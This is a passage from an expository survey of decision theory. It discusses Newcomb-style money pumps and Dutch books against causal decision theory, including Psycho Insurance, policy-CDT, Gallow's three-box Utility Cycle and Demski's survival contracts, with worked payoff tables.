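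Ahmed uses this case to challenge a popular argument for two-boxing, which says that people should not choose an act if they know that some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of acts, which followers of CDT violate here. Followers of EDT violate it too. They take one box and bet "right", which is worth 0.95 × 125 − 0.05 × 75 = $115 on average, although reversing both acts would pay $50 more under either forecast. As Neal explains, Ahmed accepts this, since his point is that "you could have done better" is no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

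In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the principle for sequences because the agent controls only one of the two acts at a time. But he still finds the case puzzling. The agent learns nothing relevant between the two stages, and what it wants doesn't change. If it could settle both stages at once, it would apparently have to choose a sequence that includes betting "wrong", since every other sequence is worse than some alternative in both columns. But when it faces the stages separately, it bets "right".

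His own best-equilibrium version of CDT recommends one-boxing and betting "right". With a predictor who almost never errs, the first stage has three equilibria: deciding on one box, worth about $125; staying undecided, worth about $75; and deciding on two boxes, worth about $25. EDT also recommends the best of these, so a defender of this version doesn't have to explain why followers of CDT end up poorer. The defender still has to accept that the agent knowingly carries out one sequence of choices when another would have earned more.

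Neal doubts that anyone could set up Newcomb Insurance without a machine that simulates people's thoughts. Neal also considers an agent that looks for the best whole sequence and therefore plans to bet "wrong". Taking one box is then worth $75 for certain and taking two is worth 200p − 25 dollars, so the two are equal when p is a half. If the agent leans towards one box, p rises and two boxes look better, and if it leans towards two boxes, p falls and one box looks better.

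To show how such an agent would reach a decision, Neal imagines a button that switches its provisional choice between one box and two, and a timer that runs out at a moment the agent can't foresee. The agent keeps pressing the button, so its final choice is effectively random, with both options equally likely. A predictor who can't foresee that choice is right only half the time, but the bet requires accuracy above 75%. Neal concludes that even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts. The agent would then have to consider that it might be the simulation. Under that assumption, taking one box and betting "right" is ratifiable and worth almost $125, so CDT and EDT agree.

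Neal argues persuasively that a predictor could not forecast agents who choose among whole sequences. The argument is less persuasive for sophisticated agents, who know that they will bet "right" and so can settle on one option. Neal grants that their decision appears stable, but doubts that an agent's first impressions should determine it. But such an agent may be as predictable as people in the original Newcomb's problem, whom Neal thinks present-day methods could predict.

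### Psycho Insurance

In Ahmed's other case, *Psycho Insurance*, the same structure produces a sure loss. The agent may press a button. Pressing costs $1 if the predictor forecast that the agent would press and pays $1 if it forecast that the agent wouldn't. Before learning the outcome, the agent may take a bet that pays $0.50 if the forecast was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong.

| Sequence | Predictor forecast pressing | Predictor forecast not pressing |
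| --- | --- | --- |
| Press, take the bet | −1 + 0.50 = −$0.50 | 1 − 1.50 = −$0.50 |
| Press, refuse the bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, take the bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

An agent that presses the button and takes the bet loses 50 cents even if the predictor is wrong. It could have guaranteed $0 by not pressing the button and refusing the bet.

The bet is worth 0.50r − 1.50(1 − r) = 2r − 1.50 dollars, so an agent that thinks the predictor is more than 75% accurate will take it. The sophisticated agent foresees this. If p is now its probability that the predictor forecast pressing, then pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth

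−1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p.

When p is above a half, pressing has the higher causal expectation. At p = 0.7, for example, not pressing appears to be worth −$0.90, so the agent presses and accepts a sure loss of $0.50. EDT recommends not pressing, which is worth almost $0.50 if the predictor is nearly always right.

Schwarz's objection, as before, is that the agent should not still hold a credence of 0.7 when it finishes deliberating. He works out where deliberation could end if the predictor makes almost no mistakes and can also foresee how a state of indecision turns out:

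| State at the end of deliberation | Expected result | If the agent pressed instead | If it didn't press instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided to press | −$0.50 | – | −$1.50 |
| Decided not to press | $0.50 | −$0.50 | – |
| Undecided, at even odds | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

All three states seem to be equilibria, because in each one the alternatives look worse. The best-equilibrium version of CDT recommends not pressing and taking the bet. An agent who follows it does this and gains 50 cents, even if the agent began with a credence of 0.7 that the predictor expected it to press. The permissive version apparently allows the agent to press and lose 50 cents for certain. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

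He also suggests a way for the permissive version to escape. The figure of −$1.50 for an agent that has decided to press assumes that it would still have taken the bet if it had not pressed. But the agent is sure that the predictor forecast pressing. If it would have kept that belief after not pressing, it would have thought the forecast wrong, refused the bet and ended up with $0. That is better than −$0.50, so deciding to press would not be an equilibrium.

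To judge whether the agent would have kept the belief, Schwarz compares someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and is sure that the opaque box is empty. He finds it defensible to say that if this person had taken only the opaque box, they would still have thought it was empty. He supports this with an agent who enjoys discovering its own mistakes so much that each discovery is worth $2,000 to it. If taking only the opaque box would have made this agent confident of finding the million, then opening the empty box would have given it a pleasant surprise worth $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 it gets by taking both boxes. The agent could then not rationally take both boxes, and only because of a false belief it would have had if it had taken one.

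Reasoning backward from the last decision usually assumes that the agent will be rational and well informed when it makes that decision. Schwarz argues that this assumption may fail when the agent asks what it would have done after an earlier choice that it considers irrational.

But if the suggestion works, it also undermines the solution he prefers. An agent that has decided not to press is sure that the predictor forecast this. If it would have kept that belief after pressing, it would have refused the bet and won $1, which is more than the 50 cents it expects. So its decision not to press isn't stable either. If a defender assumes that the agent would have taken the bet in any case, the permissive version is still open to the sure loss. If the defender instead assumes that the agent's beliefs about the forecast would have stayed the same, the sure loss disappears, but the agent can't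 settle on either act.

### Evidence that counts only after the choice

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces such losses to how CDT treats an act as evidence about things the act doesn't cause. A follower of CDT ignores this evidence when evaluating the act, but uses it in later decisions once it has acted. Ahmed thinks the mistake is to give agents a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they disregard evidence that any observer could see.

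In Psycho Insurance, the change of perspective reverses the agent's decision about the bet. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time, and that while deliberating the agent has credence 0.7 that the predictor forecast pressing. If the agent pressed and kept that credence, it would value the bet at 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 1.50 = −$0.10 and refuse it. But pressing is evidence about the forecast, so the agent's credence rises to 0.95. It now values the bet at 0.95 × 0.50 − 0.05 × 1.50 = $0.40 and takes it.

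In the opt-out case, the buyer's estimate changes twice. On Monday he values Tuesday's purchase at −$0.25, because he treats it as evidence about the boxes. While choosing on Tuesday, he ignores that evidence and values buying the better box at $0.50 or more. Once he has paid, he values the purchase at −$0.25 again. Someone can profit from the difference by offering him one deal while he ignores the evidence and another while he uses it.

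Everitt and colleagues derive the same pattern from the do-operator. With K for a state the agent cannot observe, e for what it observes next, and h for the history of its earlier acts and observations, their formula is

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(K | h) × P(e | K, h, a).

The present act a does not affect the weight P(K | h), because do(a) cuts the connection between the act and the state. But h includes the agent's earlier acts, and the agent conditions on them in the ordinary way. Once the agent has pressed the button, the press is part of h and is evidence about the forecast.

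Their rule for valuing a series of decisions treats the first act as part of the history by the time of the second, so it values any money paid after the second decision using the evidence the first act provides. In Psycho Insurance, all the money arrives after the bet. With a 95% accurate predictor, the rule therefore values pressing at −$0.50 and not pressing at $0.40, and the agent doesn't press. But the rule also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the agent makes a trivial second choice before the boxes are opened, so few defenders of CDT would want to avoid Ahmed's loss this way.

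Ahmed's diagnosis fits these cases, but a theory without this feature isn't necessarily safe in every series of decisions. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with more than one decision in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) claims more generally that every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is open to a similar charge of inconsistency over time, under the assumptions about belief that support the charges in these cases.

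### Following the plan one would have made

If the sure loss in the opt-out case arises because the buyer evaluates the options differently on Monday and Tuesday, perhaps the buyer should stick to Monday's evaluation. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory, *policy-CDT*, in which an agent follows the plan it would have committed to earlier if it could have. Paying to cancel is 20 cents worse than refusing both offers, whatever the forecast was. The buyer would therefore not choose a plan on Monday that includes the payment, so policy-CDT prevents the sure loss.

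The average loss remains because the seller has already made her forecast by Monday. A plan to buy the better box therefore still has a causal expectation of at least 50 cents, while a plan to buy nothing is worth $0. The buyer keeps his 20 cents on Monday and loses 25 cents on average on Tuesday. The single offer involves only one decision, so the plan and the act are the same, and the buyer takes a box as before. In a related result, Everitt and colleagues prove that, for their own formula, intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the same probabilities for its next observation as intervening on its next act alone.

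Choosing a plan can also leave the agent worse off in Psycho Insurance. Suppose the agent's credence that the predictor forecast pressing is 0.3 when it makes its plan. Pressing and refusing the bet then has the highest causal expectation, at 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40. If the predictor is 95% accurate, agents who do this lose 0.95 − 0.05 = $0.90 on average. A sophisticated agent with the same initial credence would have taken the bet and not pressed the button, gaining $0.40 on average.

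The buyer of boxes would do better if he looked back to before the forecast. On Saturday, committing to buy a box would have influenced what the seller put in the boxes, and would have had a causal expectation of −$0.25. Committing to buy nothing would have been worth $0, so he would have chosen that. Policy-CDT therefore needs a rule for how far back the agent should look. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider looking back to just before the agent's first decision in the scenario, and they raise two difficulties with this rule.

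In the first, the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor observes the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. A commitment to one-boxing made on Thursday would still influence the prediction, so policy-CDT recommends one-boxing on Saturday. Without the Thursday decision, it recommends taking both boxes. A trivial choice about a peppermint before the seller's forecast would likewise protect the buyer in the single offer, by leading him to buy nothing. A causal theorist is unlikely to accept that a choice about a peppermint can make this difference. Letting it do so also conflicts with separability, the principle that the right choice depends on the situation the agent now faces and not on earlier decisions.

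The other difficulty arises when the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same theory. If they follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep her husband away from Tuesday's offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend. If each spouse has a separate plan, the husband has only one decision to make and buys a box, so his wife still has reason to pay. If one plan covers both of them, the theory needs an account of why two people count as a single planner.

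A supporter of CDT could remove the dependence on peppermints by telling agents to adopt the plan they would have made before any forecast about them. Such agents would buy nothing in the Adversarial Offer, but they would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. The supporter would therefore give up the advice that most clearly distinguishes CDT from EDT.

The repair assumes that an agent would be better off if it could bind itself to a plan. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz shows that this can be false. In his version of Newcomb Insurance, the agent may toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice, including a choice to toss the coin, but can't foresee how the coin lands.

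An agent that chooses a whole plan can't rationally settle on taking one box and betting "right". If it were sure of that plan, it would be sure the box held $100, and taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would then pay $50 more. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. An agent that follows best-equilibrium CDT one decision at a time takes one box, bets "right" and gets $125. It does better because the predictor expects it to take one box and has put $100 in the box, whereas the box is empty half the time for the agent that commits to a whole plan. Schwarz concludes that the agent should not bind its later choice even if it can.

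He also shows that best-equilibrium CDT can recommend abandoning a plan halfway. In *Two Buttons*, the agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and a predictor has already predicted both decisions. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

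The only stable plan is to press both buttons, which pays $10. An agent sure that it would press only the first would prefer to press neither, which would pay $15. Once it has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible. Stopping there is now an equilibrium worth $12, and pressing the second button is one worth $10. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore recommends stopping, although the plan was to press both.

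Permissive CDT also allows the agent to press the second button. Schwarz proves that, when no relevant information arrives between decisions, a plan that permissive CDT allows at the start remains permissible after the agent has carried out part of it. In Psycho Insurance, the agent can still reach the sure loss by making a series of permitted choices without adopting a plan. Best-equilibrium CDT avoids that loss, but an agent following it cannot always count on completing the plan it would choose at the start.

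## Paying to swap one box for another

Defenders of CDT answer the cases so far by disputing what the agent believes about its own choice, or by saying that it should stay undecided. Gallow describes a game in which neither answer helps when the agent decides whether to pay, because it then has only two options and paying has the higher causal expectation however likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The agent pays $60 to exchange its box for another that it could have had for free. This is the closest thing to a classical money pump against CDT.

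### Three boxes in a circle

In *Utility Cycle*, an agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. They form a circle, with B after A, C after B, and A after C. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will take and left it empty. She put $100 in the next box and an invoice for $100 in the one after that.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
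| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time, whichever box the agent takes, and each of her two possible mistakes has a probability of 10%. Let a, b and c be the agent's credences that it will take A, B and C. The probability that she forecast A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c. Since the three credences add up to 1, this is 0.1 + 0.7a, and the probabilities of the other forecasts are 0.1 + 0.7b and 0.1 + 0.7c. The causal expectations are therefore

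A: 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

B: 70(a − c)

C: 70(b − a).

An agent who is nearly sure of taking A prefers B, one who is nearly sure of taking B prefers C, and one who is nearly sure of taking C prefers A. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to take each box, it values all three at $0. An agent who follows EDT is always indifferent, because people who take any given box average 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $0.

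Now suppose that C is no longer available. The predictor may still have forecast C by mistake, but c is 0 and b is 1 − a, so the causal expectations become

A: 70a − 70

B: 70a.

B's expected payoff is $70 higher than A's for every value of a. In the table, B pays $100 more than A if the forecast was A or B, and $200 less if it was C. With C unavailable, a forecast of C is a mistake, which has a probability of 10%, so B's advantage is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $70. Likewise, C is $70 ahead of B when A is unavailable, and A is $70 ahead of C when B is unavailable.

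The professor with three contracts also had circular preferences, but his came from an unusual trade-off between salary and prestige, whereas this agent cares only about money.

### The assistant's offer

Suppose an assistant collects the box. The agent names one, and the assistant then offers to collect the next one instead for $60. The third box is no longer available, the agent's answer is final, and the predictor forecast which box the assistant would end up collecting. The agent knows all of this from the start.

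If the agent named A, its options are now worth

keep A: 70a − 70

swap to B: 70a − 60,

where a is its credence that it will keep A. If it is sure it will keep A, the two options are worth $0 and $10. If it is sure it will swap, they are worth −$70 and −$60. Swapping is $10 better in both cases, so it pays. If it named B it pays for C, and if it named C it pays for A. Foreseeing the offer doesn't help, because there is no box it could name that it would then keep.

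Of the agents who pay, 80% receive an empty box and lose $60, 10% gain $40, and 10% lose $160. The average loss is $60. An agent that paid for B could have named B and refused the swap, which would have left it $60 better off whatever the forecast was. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent loses $60 every time.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right with probability r and her two possible mistakes are equally likely, the agent expects the next box to be worth 50(3r − 1) dollars more than its current one, and will pay any smaller fee to swap. The difference is $25 at 50% accuracy, and it is positive whenever she does better than a random guess among three boxes.

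The assistant can also collect more than one fee. Suppose he announces in advance that he will make three offers, each of them whether or not the agent accepted the earlier ones. At the last offer, the agent will pay for the next box, whichever box it has. It foresees this at the second offer, so it knows that accepting will move its final box one place further round the circle. That move is worth $70 to the agent and costs $60, so it accepts, and the same reasoning applies to the first offer. The agent pays $180 in total and ends up with the box it named at the start. If a refusal ended the series, the agent would use the same foresight to stop after one payment.

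Two-boxers will find it hard to reject the reasoning behind the swap. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that keeps A leaves $100 behind in B, and one that swaps to B avoids the bill in A. B is $100 better than A whichever forecast the predictor made, just as box M is always $10 better than box L in Gallow's small version of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who refuses to swap needs to explain why the argument works for M but not for B.

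### Who has to pay

Gallow's argument uses only a weak part of CDT, which Gallow calls *Minimal CDT*. Write U(X | Y) for the causal expectation of X on the supposition that the agent will choose Y. Minimal CDT applies to choices between two options, and it requires X if

U(X | X) > U(Y | X) and U(X | Y) > U(Y | Y).

The principle says that the agent must choose X if X has the higher causal expectation whichever option the agent supposes it will choose. This requires choosing box M in the small version of Newcomb's problem. The principle has no implications in *Death in Damascus*, because neither city has the higher causal expectation under both suppositions.

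Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce accept Minimal CDT, although they disagree about how deliberation should end. So do several philosophers who have revised CDT. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, designed a theory to stay as close as possible to CDT while agreeing with common judgments about Egan's cases. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* compares every pair of options and chooses by the overall results. Barnett, Spencer and Gallow have also proposed revisions. All of these theories require the $60 payment.

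Changing how the agent treats its act credences therefore does not prevent the loss. Permissive CDT and best-equilibrium CDT both recommend paying to swap, because swapping is the only equilibrium. An agent also pays if it follows the cautious rule that kept the buyer out of the Adversarial Offer. It judges each option by the act credence that is worst for that option, which gives −$70 for keeping A and −$60 for swapping. An agent with the kind of risk aversion that made the Frustrater's envelope attractive pays too. With p² as the weight, swapping is better by 17 − 14a dollars, which is positive for every act credence a from 0 to 1.

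### Two principles that seem to fail

Gallow uses the game to raise two further problems for Minimal CDT. The first concerns the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which holds that if X is impermissible in a choice between X and Y, adding a third option cannot make X permissible. In a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a man chooses steak over chicken. The waiter then mentions that there is also fish, and the man says that in that case he will have the chicken.

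Suppose at least one box is permissible when all three are available. If that box is A, it is nevertheless impermissible in a choice between A and B. Likewise, B is impermissible in a choice between B and C, and C is impermissible in a choice between C and A. So whichever box is permissible among the three, Minimal CDT seems to violate the principle.

The other principle concerns choices made in stages. Suppose an agent may choose something other than X when choosing among X, Y and Z all at once. If the agent is instead offered X first, and chooses between Y and Z only if it declines, then it should also be permissible to decline X. The principle assumes that the agent is certain to stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected between the stages.

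To see the conflict, consider two staged games with the same boxes:

- In the first, the agent may take A or go on to choose between B and C. It knows that it would go on to take C, so it is really choosing between A and C, and Minimal CDT requires A.
- In the second, the agent may take B or go on to choose between A and C. It knows that it would go on to take A, so it is really choosing between B and A, and Minimal CDT requires B.

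If B is permissible when the agent chooses among all three boxes at once, then the agent need not choose A, so it should be allowed to decline A in the first staged game. If B is not permissible, some other box is, so the agent should be allowed to decline B in the second. But minimal CDT forbids declining A in the first game and declining B in the second.

A game called *Pay or A* can also extract the $60. The agent first decides whether to pay $60. If it pays, it plays the staged game that starts with B; otherwise, it plays the one that starts with A. It foresees that it will take B if it pays and A if it doesn't, so it is choosing between B for $60 and A for free. B is still worth $10 more to it after the payment, so it pays to change the order of its options. It could have refused to pay, declined A and taken B, which would have left it $60 better off under every forecast.

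### When a new option is irrelevant

A causal theorist could give up the independence principle, as Wedgwood and Barnett do. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* accepts that adding an option may sometimes change the ranking of the others, but argues that under Wedgwood's proposal it does so in many cases where it clearly shouldn't. A theorist could also say that no box is permissible when all three are available, which is Harper's view of similar problems.

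Gallow prefers to keep the principles and deny that they apply here. They apply only if the smaller choice is really part of the larger one, which isn't always the case. A guest at her boss's house may choose soda when the boss offers soda or beer, but beer when the boss also offers whiskey. She wants to seem neither strait-laced nor drunk, and the offer of whiskey changes how choosing beer would look.

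A simple test would require that adding an option change neither the original options' payoffs in each state nor what choosing them would indicate about the states. Adding the whiskey fails this test because it changes what the guest can expect a beer to achieve. Adding C to a choice between A and B passes, so the violations still count unless the test is stricter.

One could require the act credences to stay the same. But in a choice between A and B, the credences in those two acts already add up to 1, so C would need a credence of zero. The independence principle would then never apply to an agent that gives each of its options a nonzero credence. One could instead require the probabilities of the forecasts to stay the same, but these change as the agent makes up its mind. Deliberating would then be enough to give the agent a new decision, and its reasoning about the old one would be wasted.

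Gallow's own addition, *No New Cycles*, requires that the new option not create a cycle of preferences with the original ones. Each preference in the cycle is the one the agent should have if it could choose only between those two options. C fails this condition. The agent should prefer A to C and C to B, which gives it a reason to prefer A to B that it didn't have when C was unavailable. The choice between A and B is therefore not part of the choice among all three, so neither the independence principle nor the principle about staged choices applies.

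This may look like a way of excusing exactly the cases in which Minimal CDT gets into trouble, but the revised principle still rules something out. In *Fortunate Prediction*, boxes F and F* each hold $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take either of them, and G holds $60 if she expected it to take G. Otherwise the boxes are empty, and she is right 80% of the time. An agent that starts with equal credences in its options gets these causal expectations:

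| Boxes available | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F and G | $25 | $30 |
| F, F* and G | $30 | $24 |

Adding a duplicate of F makes F permissible for an agent that relies on these starting credences. The preferences here do not form a circle, so the revised principle applies and the agent violates it. Best-equilibrium CDT recommends G both times, because deciding on G is worth $48 and deciding on F is worth $40.

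Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* shows that Minimal CDT never conflicts with the revised principles by giving a theory that satisfies them all. The theory extends the scoring rule described earlier to choices with more than two options. The agent ranks its preferences between pairs of options by strength and ignores any that would complete a cycle with stronger ones. In one example, the preference for P over Q has a strength of 115, for Q over R 80, and for R over P only 15, so the agent ignores the last and takes P. In Utility Cycle, the three preferences are equally strong, so the agent is indifferent among the boxes. Barnett, by contrast, allows the preferences to form a cycle.

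The repair removes the charge of inconsistency but doesn't save the agent any money. An agent that follows Gallow's theory is indifferent while all three boxes are available, but it pays $60 to swap once the third box is gone. Gallow accepts this loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons among the agent's successive selves.

### How the boxes are filled for agents who swap

When the agent first names a box, it knows that it will swap, so naming A means getting B and paying $60. Schwarz argues that this first choice has no equilibrium if the predictor never makes a mistake, because an agent that is sure it will name one box would rather name another. He values indecision at −$160, which is worse than choosing any box directly.

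The figure of −$160 seems to be a slip. It assumes that the agent receives the box it named, which contains the bill, but the swap gives it the next box, which is empty. The agent therefore loses only the $60 fee, as Schwarz's own table of complete plans shows. For an agent at even odds, naming a given box is worth $40, −$60 or −$160 with equal probability, which also averages −$60. Naming any of the boxes looks no better than staying undecided, so indecision at even odds is an equilibrium after all.

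This correction makes CDT's verdict harder to defend. In the Adversarial Offer with an opt-out, Schwarz could describe Monday's payment as a precaution against a stupid purchase on Tuesday. Here the agent can name a box on a whim without making any mistake, and CDT then requires it to pay to swap that box for another. Schwarz finds the payment odd because the three boxes are obviously on a par.

The predictor must be able to foresee how the agent's indecision ends. Otherwise, all three forecasts would be equally likely after the agent had named a box, and the agent would have no reason to swap. Pay or A avoids this complication because the agent is in effect choosing between two boxes at every stage, and CDT ranks them the same way whatever the agent expects to do.

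Complete plans raise another difficulty. Each plan that includes a swap is $60 worse than choosing the final box at the start and keeping it, so an agent choosing a plan should be undecided among the three plans without a swap. But a CDT agent can't carry out any of them. Gallow suggested that this was a counterexample to Schwarz's proof that permissive CDT lets an agent continue a plan it allowed at the start. Schwarz replied that the proof covers only plans an agent can rationally settle on, and here it can't settle on any. If it used a random device, the result would be new information, which the proof also excludes. But he agreed that the proof's conclusion appears to fail if the permitted plans include those an agent might carry out because of how its indecision ends.

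Schwarz doubts that the agent's attitude to swapping changes once it has named a box. If the predictor foresees everything, the contents depend on whether she expected a swap:

| | She forecast a swap | She forecast no swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box the agent names | −$100 | $0 |
| Next box | $0 | $100 |

The next box is $100 better in both columns, so an agent that could decide in advance whether to swap, without also deciding which box to name, would want to swap.

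Schwarz also uses these contents to explain why followers of CDT do worse. They face the contents in the first column, while followers of EDT face those in the second. When the assistant makes his offer, a follower of CDT has a box with a bill in it and can swap it for an empty one, while a follower of EDT has an empty box and turns down $100. Schwarz concludes that the game favours followers of EDT, as Newcomb's problem does, though more subtly.

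Gallow denies that agents lose because of poor opportunities, since every agent faces one box with $100, one empty box and one with a bill. Schwarz grants that the first-stage options are no worse for followers of CDT, and this limits the comparison with Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have left with more than $1,000, but an agent that names A and pays for B could have named B and kept it, saving $60, or named C and won $100.

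## Turning any gap between do() and conditioning into a Dutch book

Gallow's boxes and Oesterheld and Conitzer's offers are games designed to exploit followers of CDT. Abram Demski constructs such a game from any decision in which an act's causal expectation differs from its conditional expectation, by adding two side bets on the decision's outcome. The agent values one bet with do() and the other by ordinary conditioning, and the bookmaker profits from the difference.

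### A bet on survival

*Dutch-Booking CDT* applies the idea to the man in Damascus. If travel is free, survival is worth 10 and the two cities are equally likely, his chance of surviving is 50% under do() and 1% under conditioning. Assume that side payments matter to him equally whether he lives or dies, perhaps because his family will inherit them.

As he chooses a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He evaluates the bet together with the journey, so he uses do(), which gives him a 0.5 chance of survival. He values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and takes it. Just after he acts, but before he learns where Death is, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. His act is now a fact, so he conditions on it, and his chance of survival falls to 0.01. He expects the promise to cost him 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, so he accepts. If he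 survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, and if he dies, neither is made. Either way, he has paid 1 and received 0.5, so he loses 0.5.

Foresight doesn't save him, because the bookmaker makes the later offer to everyone, including travellers who refused the bet. The side payments alone come to:

| | If he survives | If he dies | Causal expectation | Conditional expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
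| Bet and promise | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.97 |
| Promise only | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He knows that he will make the promise later whatever he does now, so he compares −0.5 for the bet and the promise together with −1 for the promise alone, and takes the bet. He would rather bet and then refuse to promise, but he cannot bind himself to refuse.

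Demski expected the example to generalise, and asked in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* what assumptions a theorem would need. One reply describes a game in which followers of CDT lose money without a mind-reader, though it isn't a Dutch book. Each member of a large crowd answers "Sensible" or "Exceptional". "Sensible" earns $1. In addition, those in the majority lose $2, and those in the minority gain $2. If p is a player's probability that most people will answer "Sensible", the causal expectations are 3 − 4p dollars for "Sensible" and 4p − 2 for "Exceptional". These add up to $1, so at least one is 50 cents or more, and a follower of CDT would play even if free to leave. But players who all reason alike give the same answer, so each loses $1 or $2, and the organiser profits until their answers start to differ.

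### The cosmic ray

Alex Appel doubted that the survival bet would work outside Damascus. In Appel's example, an agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10, and it loses 1,000 if a cosmic ray hits it. The agent prefers the left path, so when it goes right, a ray has nearly always disrupted its decision. Going right therefore has a causal expectation of about −10 but a conditional expectation of about −1,010.

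A bookmaker might try to exploit this gap with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent takes the right path unharmed. Going right with the bet is worth about −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. The agent now has a good reason to go right, so going right is no longer a sign of a ray, and the gap closes.

Demski replied by moving the purchase to before the decision and shrinking the stakes. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million and a ray always sends the agent right. Beforehand, the agent can pay one millionth for a bet that pays 2 if a ray hits it and it goes right. The bet is worth two millionths, so the agent buys it. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. The agent means to go left, and under do(left) the bet cannot pay, so it sells and loses 0.9 millionths overall.

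A follower of CDT has a good answer to this version. The agent controls its intention, and if a ray can still send it to the right after it has decided to go left, the bet is still worth two millionths and the agent should not sell it for less. Applying do() to the intention makes the ray part of the environment, and the gap disappears. This answer doesn't help the traveller, since Death foresees which city he will decide on.

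### A contract on any act

Demski's revised argument gives these bets a general form. Write C for the causal expectation of an act a, E for its conditional expectation, and U for the value the agent actually gets, leaving side bets out. Suppose that C is higher than E. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays C − U if the agent does a and is void if it does anything else. (If C is lower than E, the contract pays U − C.) The agent is not yet choosing between the acts, so it uses its ordinary probabilities:

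value of the contract before the choice = P(a) × (C − E).

The bookmaker charges less than this, so the agent buys. While the agent is choosing an act, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for half the price. The agent can now combine each act with selling or keeping the contract. Under do(a), the expected value of U is C, so the contract is worth C − C = 0. Under do(b) for any other act b, the contract is void. CDT therefore recommends selling, whichever act the agent picks.

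For the traveller, C is 5 and E is 0.1. A contract on Aleppo pays him 5 if he goes there and dies, and costs him 5 if he goes there and survives. With an act credence of 0.5, the contract is worth 0.5 × (5 − 0.1) = 2.45. He buys it for 1 and sells it for 0.5.

| What happens | Probability | Side payments if he keeps the contract | Side payments if he sells it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He goes to Aleppo and dies | 0.495 | 5 − 1 = 4 | −0.5 |
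| He goes to Aleppo and survives | 0.005 | −5 − 1 = −6 | −0.5 |
| He stays in Damascus | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Buying the contract was a good trade. It brings the value of the journey to Aleppo to exactly 5 whether the traveller lives or dies, so if he kept it and went, he would be sure of 4 after paying for it. Without the contract, he can expect only 0.1. His mistake, if it is one, is selling it. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the purchase is the bad trade and the later promise is the good one. In both versions, he uses do() to evaluate the trade that loses on average.

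The bookmaker has to make the offer while the traveller is choosing, because that is the only time the contract looks worthless to him with either city. If the bookmaker offered 0.5 before the traveller began to choose, he would refuse, since he would value the contract at 2.45. After setting out for Aleppo, he would value it at 4.9.

A sophisticated traveller might foresee the sale and decline to pay 1 for a contract he will sell for 0.5. But the bookmaker can again make the later offer to everyone, so that a traveller without a contract receives 0.5 for agreeing to pay whatever the contract would have paid. The traveller knows in advance that he will accept. Without a contract, he expects to net 0.5 − 2.45 = −1.95 from the side bets, whereas with one he loses only 0.5, so he buys.

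The bookmaker sets his prices using only C, E and the act credence, all of which the agent knows. He profits without learning where Death is or which city the traveller will pick.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against CDT in a different way, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of a half or a third when she wakes. Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book in 2004 against followers of CDT who answer a half, and the 2020 paper adds one against those who answer a third. It attributes this to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence its decision. That diagnosis would also fit a traveller facing a Death who never errs, because do() gives survival half the weight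 even though the traveller knows he will not survive.

### What the recipe assumes

The contract has a positive price only if the agent gives the act a positive probability. In Gallow's small version of Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's credence that it will take box L. The causal expectation of L is then 10 + 80q dollars and its conditional expectation is $90, so a contract on L is worth

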